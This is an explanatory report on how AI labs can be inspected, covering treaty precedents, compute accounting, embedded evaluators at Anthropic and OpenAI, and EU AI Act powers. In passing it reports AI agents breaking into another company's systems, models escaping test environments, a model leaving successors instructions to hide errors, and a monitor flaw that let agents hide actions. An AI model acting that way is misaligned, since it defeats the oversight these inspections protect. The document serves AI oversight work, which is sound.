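# Inspecting AI labs: access rights, technical tools, due process and obstruction by host states

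## What an inspection of an AI lab is and why access is disputed

An inspection of an AI lab is an outsider's check on whether the company has kept to a rule or promise about how it builds and runs AI. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, the small group, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The inspector may come from a government, an international body or a private organisation with a contract. Arms-control specialists would call this verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

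The matter became urgent in 2026. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

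### What an inspector looks for

The most obvious breach is an unreported training run. Training is the computation that turns data into a model. Many existing and proposed rules apply once a run passes a certain size, so a company can break them by not reporting a large run or by presenting it as several small ones. A company might also skip a safety test it had promised, not report an incident, or use its chips in ways the rules don't allow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects data center inspectors to look for secret training runs and for chips that have been tampered with or smuggled out.

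*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides inspection into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the company's declarations are true, meaning that it developed its models the way it claims and that its test results hold. They also have to establish that the declarations are complete, meaning that they account for every hour of use at the known data centers and that nobody is running a data center the inspectors don't know about.

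Inspectors need rules they can check, and "develop AI safely" is too vague to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims before discussing ways to verify them. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may confirm beyond doubt that a model scored below a set threshold on a risk test, but the threshold itself may be wrong. Some claims cannot yet be verified at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers themselves cannot directly verify many properties of their own models. Inspection therefore tends to focus on facts about the process, such as how much computing power went into a model and whether the company ran the tests it said it would.

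### Where the evidence lies

Part of an inspection takes place in the data center. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes inspectors who count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras to monitor the site after they leave.

More of what an inspector examines is digital. With the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training), an inspector can rerun a safety test instead of relying on the company's reported score. Code repositories and job logs show what the company ran and when. Internal messages can show what staff knew about a problem and what they decided to do about it. For this reason, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could read its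 internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to question plant staff, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this right as a precedent for AI.

Inspectors may receive incomplete records even when the company cooperates. After the Hugging Face incident, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

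*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and no substitute for continuous monitoring. The survey also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The researchers who drew up the scale call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could therefore count chips in a cooperative company's building with existing technology, but they would probably need new technology to catch a company trying to deceive them.

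### Three legal bases for access

A company can consent to an inspection by signing a contract that sets which systems, records and people the outsiders may see. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period, get access this way. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and these auditors will also get access by consent. Consent is quick and can give outsiders deep access, but the company sets the limits.

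The second basis is domestic law or, in Europe, EU law. Belfield sketches how a legal duty might grow, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs, later giving auditors regular reports on how their biggest data centers are used, and eventually admitting inspectors who would check the chips against the reports. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission powers over frontier developers. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law requires these developers even to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some state laws do. In China, according to the same article, the state has ample power over technology companies but divides supervision among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work in private institutes with no authority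 to demand access to a model.

National law has little force in another country's data center, so inspecting one requires a treaty in which a state accepts foreign or international inspectors on its own territory. The state where the lab or data center stands is called the host state. Its cooperation matters a great deal, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) has a separate category for methods that work only if the state under suspicion approves them. Such treaties for AI exist only as proposals. One idea in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is an international search warrant, which would need approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

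These bases differ in practice when a company or state refuses an inspection. A company that has only agreed to visits voluntarily may be within its rights to refuse the next one. A law or treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and can also treat it as a sign that the company or state is hiding something. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for that presumption.

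### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

Almost everything an inspector would want to see is also worth stealing. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Code and training logs contain methods that a company has spent years and large sums developing. If a military depends on the chips, a list of their locations can help an attacker.

The central conflict over inspecting AI labs is the tradeoff between transparency and security, which is already visible at company level. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that AI companies fear evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. A third said that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The two kinds of information cannot be separated if the technique that makes a model good is also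 what makes it dangerous.

The same conflict has shaped treaties between states. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the category that required intrusive verification, as an article in War on the Rocks notes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives two more examples. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, largely because effective checks would have required collecting information, possibly trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would learn how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him.

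Harack and colleagues also explain that the conflict is worse when the information is more sensitive, when an inspection reveals more than the point at issue, and when the other side knows less already. A check that showed only compliance would do the inspected side no harm. If foreign intelligence services have already seen everything an inspector might see by accident, the inspection gives away no secrets.

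The AI Frontiers commentary calls for "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would visit each other's frontier developers and read their messages, work logs, code and computing records. It accepts that trade secrets would leak, but argues that a determined state can get them anyway because staff move between labs, insiders take bribes and networks have security holes. This argument is plausible, but it depends on both countries already being good at stealing each other's secrets, and Harack and colleagues doubt that even great powers can count on a reliable view of each other's AI programs. If they are right, open inspection would still reveal secrets that the other country doesn't have. The argument also does little to reassure a company that worries about a domestic competitor.

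The other hope is to make inspections reveal less. Cryptographers have developed methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without showing them the data. An article in Lawfare presents this as a way for the United States and China to check compliance with a treaty without giving up their secrets. Recent AI chips support a version of this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this version is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. The board reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

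### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A state can show that it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because any tour it gives covers only the places it chose to show. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, and it applies to most of what an AI inspector tries to establish. For example, the claim that a company carried out no secret training run covers every chip the company could have used.

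Inspecting bodies have found partial answers. They build their work around declarations, because a specific list of sites and activities can be shown to be false, and they also look for omissions. Because computing power is finite, they can also use a method called compute accounting, which limits how large a hidden run could have been but doesn't rule one out. For example, a data center with 100,000 chips that ran for 30 days has a capacity of 3 million chip-days. If inspectors can confirm that declared jobs used 2.8 million of them, any hidden run in that building used at most 200,000.

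The ceiling holds only for chips the inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues concede that a secret chip factory would make the total wrong, though money and engineers that go into known factories are not available for hidden ones. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so its production records would be a good place to start counting. But counting chips doesn't show how much computing power a violation needs. AI research requires relatively few chips, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns, and a ceiling low enough to rule out a giant training run may leave plenty of room for forbidden experiments.

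Satellites can show the rough size of a data center, but not whether its chips are training a medical model or a cyberweapon. Satellites and other outside methods are better suited to finding undeclared data centers, and the best evidence that one exists may come from someone who worked there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance to find hidden capacity, five include protection for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence and interviews.

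### Who does the inspecting

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create an inspection body. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. A treaty can also use an existing body, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

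Two teams at a research sprint run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026 measured how common these arrangements are, using the centre's data on 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that states inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%) and in 53% of the 38 multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty inspects in 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing body in 21%. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives the same result, with the two kinds of body combined at 47.4%. The papers give different numbers of agreements behind the data, 31 in the first and 33 in the second.

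Andersson Sundén and colleagues see strong precedent here for institutional inspectors under a multilateral AI treaty, and they propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. The precedent is weaker than that, since states did the checking themselves in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice checks of suspect sites, offer better support. Institutional bodies handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for these inspections, although they handled only 21% of mechanisms overall. That sample is small, and the data cover what treaties provide for, not whether inspectors caught anyone. Chennery and colleagues more cautiously propose starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee labs, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

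An AI inspectorate would also face problems that older inspectorates largely avoided. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 protocols still largely hold, but AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures. Inspectors would also be hard to retain. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

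## Access that companies grant by agreement

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement in their models. As a first step he pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. He said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the pledge and give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI later said that its assessors should have "editorial independence".

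This was a large change. Until recently, companies normally called in outside reviewers shortly before a model's public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A reviewer who arrives that late can see how the model scores on a test but not why. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave the example of a test for whether a model resists being shut down, where only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether the company trained the model to do well on it.

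On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC (2026). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It did not specify who should pay the evaluators, what they may see or whom they report to, so the companies and the evaluators had to settle those questions in contracts.

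### From contract to report

An embedded evaluation begins with the company and the evaluators negotiating which questions the evaluators will try to answer and about which models. They then agree on access, computing resources and safety arrangements. The evaluators work on site, usually on the company's own machines, and talk to its staff. Before they publish, the company checks their draft for confidential information and may also want time to fix problems. Allowing that time is one of the seven principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

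In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

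OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public received a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot probably improved OpenAI's monitoring. It did much less to help outsiders judge whether they can trust that monitoring, which an inspection also needs to do.

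Control over publication became the main point of dispute in the autumn. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were also discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

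It was already common for companies to have some influence over the text evaluators published. According to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final wording.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. But when it announced the arrangement in September, it said the details of what Faculty could see and how it would report were still unsettled, according to Reuters.

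Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. According to CNBC, the company said publicly that the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which was to train around 30,000 professionals, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so a damning report on Claude would hurt a product that its consultants recommend. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI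 look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but the same objection would apply if it evaluated OpenAI.

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid some of this by funding their own work. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment isn't enough, because an auditor may still wonder whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to grant it access again.

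Anthropic gave METR much better terms than the summer pilot at OpenAI had. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

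Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. But it says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

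Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

So far only METR has employee-level access. Anthropic has a middle tier for evaluators who receive less information but can publish without approval, and a bottom tier for narrow reviews that need its approval before publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore block publication of an outside review of one of the most dangerous things its models might help someone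 do. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI lab will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Banks also differ from AI companies that grant access by agreement in that they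 cannot choose their examiners or decline to have any.

Readers may have to take much of even a good report on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. Anthropic's report relied heavily on such evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

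### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, on terms that differ a good deal.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may examine selected models, including unreleased ones, along with checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of OpenAI's interventions in training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. They also get computing power to run their own tests.

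METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. METR may question checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did and what the monitors caught. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi, a newsletter on AI. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

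According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research lab Transluce has six weeks on site at OpenAI to assess the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce receives the tests, their results and selected models, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

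Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will use its own software to monitor training runs and help fix problems in them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi fairly remarks that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is poorly suited to certify models it helped to debug.

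The newsletter's more serious point is that none of the programme's four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators are studying models and the tests OpenAI runs on them, so they could all do excellent work without discovering that a manager had skipped a promised test.

### What Apollo's terms would do to a bad finding

Apollo is investigating "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

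OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an OpenAI engineer saw a newer model do something worse, such as leaving its successors instructions for evading a monitor, whether the public heard about it would depend on several clauses in Apollo's agreement.

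Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If the engineer saw the behaviour in a model outside the agreement, Apollo would have no right to the records. It could report that it had not examined that model, but readers would have no reason to suspect a problem with it.

Within the agreed scope, OpenAI may still withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has promised not to conceal data merely for being unfavourable, but Apollo would struggle to check whether it kept that promise. Logs that contained the model's instructions would probably also reveal how OpenAI trains its models, so the company could truthfully cite intellectual property as a reason to withhold them even if they were also unfavourable.

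OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. The engineer could therefore make the allegation to Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, and might well decide to keep quiet.

Even if the engineer is on the list and does talk, Apollo can't publish what it hears unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The conversation would still be useful as a lead. Apollo could query the relevant checkpoint, and if it found the instructions, it could publish without OpenAI's confirmation. Without access to the checkpoint, it would need the attestation. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees make mistakes and outsiders misunderstand them, but it also gives the company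 a say over testimony against itself. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions Apollo can draw.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo could then report that a model had tried to evade monitoring while the transcripts that proved it stayed secret. If OpenAI disputed the finding, nobody outside the two companies could read the transcripts and decide who was right.

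OpenAI's protocols also provide for a disclosure period before publication. This makes sense for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. In the engineer's case, the public might not learn of the behaviour until OpenAI could say it had dealt with it.

Apollo's main protection is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo plans two reports, and each will list the questions it couldn't assess. This makes it hard for OpenAI to present a narrow check as a broad finding that nothing is wrong. But when Apollo reports that it couldn't assess a claim, readers still won't know whether the missing evidence is alarming.

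These terms make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress a bad finding that Apollo has already proved, but much easier to leave Apollo without the evidence to prove one. That seemed to be happening by early December, if EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) is accurate. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

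### The October dismissals and the meaning of "employee-like"

In October, while it was negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

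Both accounts could be true. If a company classes safety information as sensitive, an employee can break its rules by being frank with an evaluator. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished candour. The difference may not matter much to the remaining staff, who have seen colleagues who worked with evaluators lose their jobs. On 14 October, METR proposed a partial remedy by asking developers to allow private interviews with staff.

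All three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given what Altman had already said in public. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The evaluators themselves don't claim to have the access Altman described. Transluce said that its access did not meet the "employee-level" or "employee-like" standard, and Apollo said that its terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

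OpenAI responds that the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. It told the American broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, that there is a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, which is true and a good reason to start with pilots. But the lack of standards is a weaker reason to limit staff contact, because a month earlier Anthropic had told its employees that they could talk to METR as they would to a colleague.

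## Access that EU and US law can compel

The European Commission can now demand much of the access that METR and Apollo had to negotiate for. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and a developer that refuses to let it test a model risks a large fine. US law compels much less access and mostly requires developers to file reports, although Illinois will also start requiring audits in 2028.

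The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the models. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risks", a class meant for the most advanced models, must also address the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

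### From a first question to a fine

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says that it may turn to its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient.

The Act also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, but does not require one in any of these cases.

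The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the developer has to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own work.

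"Anything else it needs" is broad and could plausibly cover internal messages about a skipped safety test, which OpenAI's outside assessors could not read. But the company would do the searching, so the Commission would have to trust it to look in the right places and hand over what it found.

The next step, under Article 92, is to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and it needs one of two grounds. It may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. This second ground requires neither an unsatisfactory answer nor a suspected violation, so in an emergency the AI Office could test a model without first requesting information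 under Article 91.

*Article 93* lets the Commission request corrective measures where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation and copyright policy, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then make those commitments binding.

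Suppose a developer reports testing whether its new model helps people make biological weapons, but gives few details. The Commission would ask for the test records. If the records did not settle the question, it could demand access to the model and rerun the test. If the model then gave dangerous help, the Commission could request stronger safeguards and fine the developer for ignoring the request.

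Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine for each is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must hear the developer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

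The threat of a fine may not be enough to get access from a developer that expects an evaluation to uncover a serious violation, because the fine for the violation could be as large as the fine for refusing access. Refusal also prevents the Commission from completing the evaluation it needs before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk.

The more serious threat is losing the European market. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without completing an evaluation. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the rules. That would hurt a company that sells to European customers, but it matters far less for a model the company uses only internally, because there is nothing to withdraw.

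### What a developer must open to the Commission

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission filled in the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

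The final text lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. An evaluator could use this ability to alter a model's internal activity while it is answering, for example to find out whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that. On paper, then, the Commission can order the technical side of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised.

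The Commission has to set out each demand for access in a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The access it requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If evaluators could answer their question through an ordinary interface, the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the model's weights.

The developer must then provide the access without undue delay and within the time limit. It must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Without this rule, a developer could grant access but give evaluators a connection too slow for them to finish their tests. The Commission may also specify a minimum speed and capacity.

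The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This matters because a developer that could read the test questions would learn what the Commission was worried about and could train the model to pass. But companies also use logs to find out who copied their weights. With logging off, the developer would find it much harder to trace a leak and would depend on the Commission's own security.

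All of this access concerns a particular model. The regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts the model, but not the clusters that trained it, and it provides no way to count chips or verify a data center's workload. The Commission has to know that a model exists before it can demand access. It relies partly on developers to tell it, since they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These powers are therefore much better suited to checking whether a company's declaration is true than to finding what it left out.

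### Who does the testing

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission normally finds them through an open call with published criteria, and it may keep a standing list from such a call and pick from it without a further selection. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement procedures.

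Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments by the Commission. The expert must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate information security.

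The developer can't veto an expert's appointment. It can submit reasoned objections, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Under OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, the company in many cases approves the individual members of an evaluation team.

The independence rules may leave the Commission short of candidates. METR, Apollo and Transluce know the frontier developers' systems better than almost any other outsiders because they signed agreements with those developers. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not automatically disqualify evaluators who have them, so the Commission could still appoint METR. It would have to explain why a group that depends on Anthropic's consent for one project is independent enough to judge Anthropic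 in another. If it excluded everyone with a recent contract, it would probably end up with evaluators who needed months to learn the systems.

### Whether officials may enter the building

When the Commission supervises general-purpose models, it has no right to enter premises, question staff or seize records. Neither Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation provides these powers. The regulation's reference to "infrastructure" access probably does not include physical entry to a server room, because the regulation only fills in the details of Article 92, which covers technical means of reaching a model.

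This summer the Commission gained strong on-site powers in a closely related but separate area. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, explained that the Commission could not directly conduct interviews or inspections under the Act, except when acting as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks products on sale. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has since spelled out that exception in a new Article 75a. The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

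Under Article 75a, AI Office officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and files during the inspection, but they do not confiscate original records. If the company obstructs them, the national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, though some member states require a court to authorise this first.

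These powers apply to AI systems, meaning products built on a model. Under *Article 75*, the AI Office is responsible for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office could enter an OpenAI office in Europe to check whether ChatGPT follows the rules for systems, but not to check whether OpenAI had assessed the systemic risks of the underlying model.

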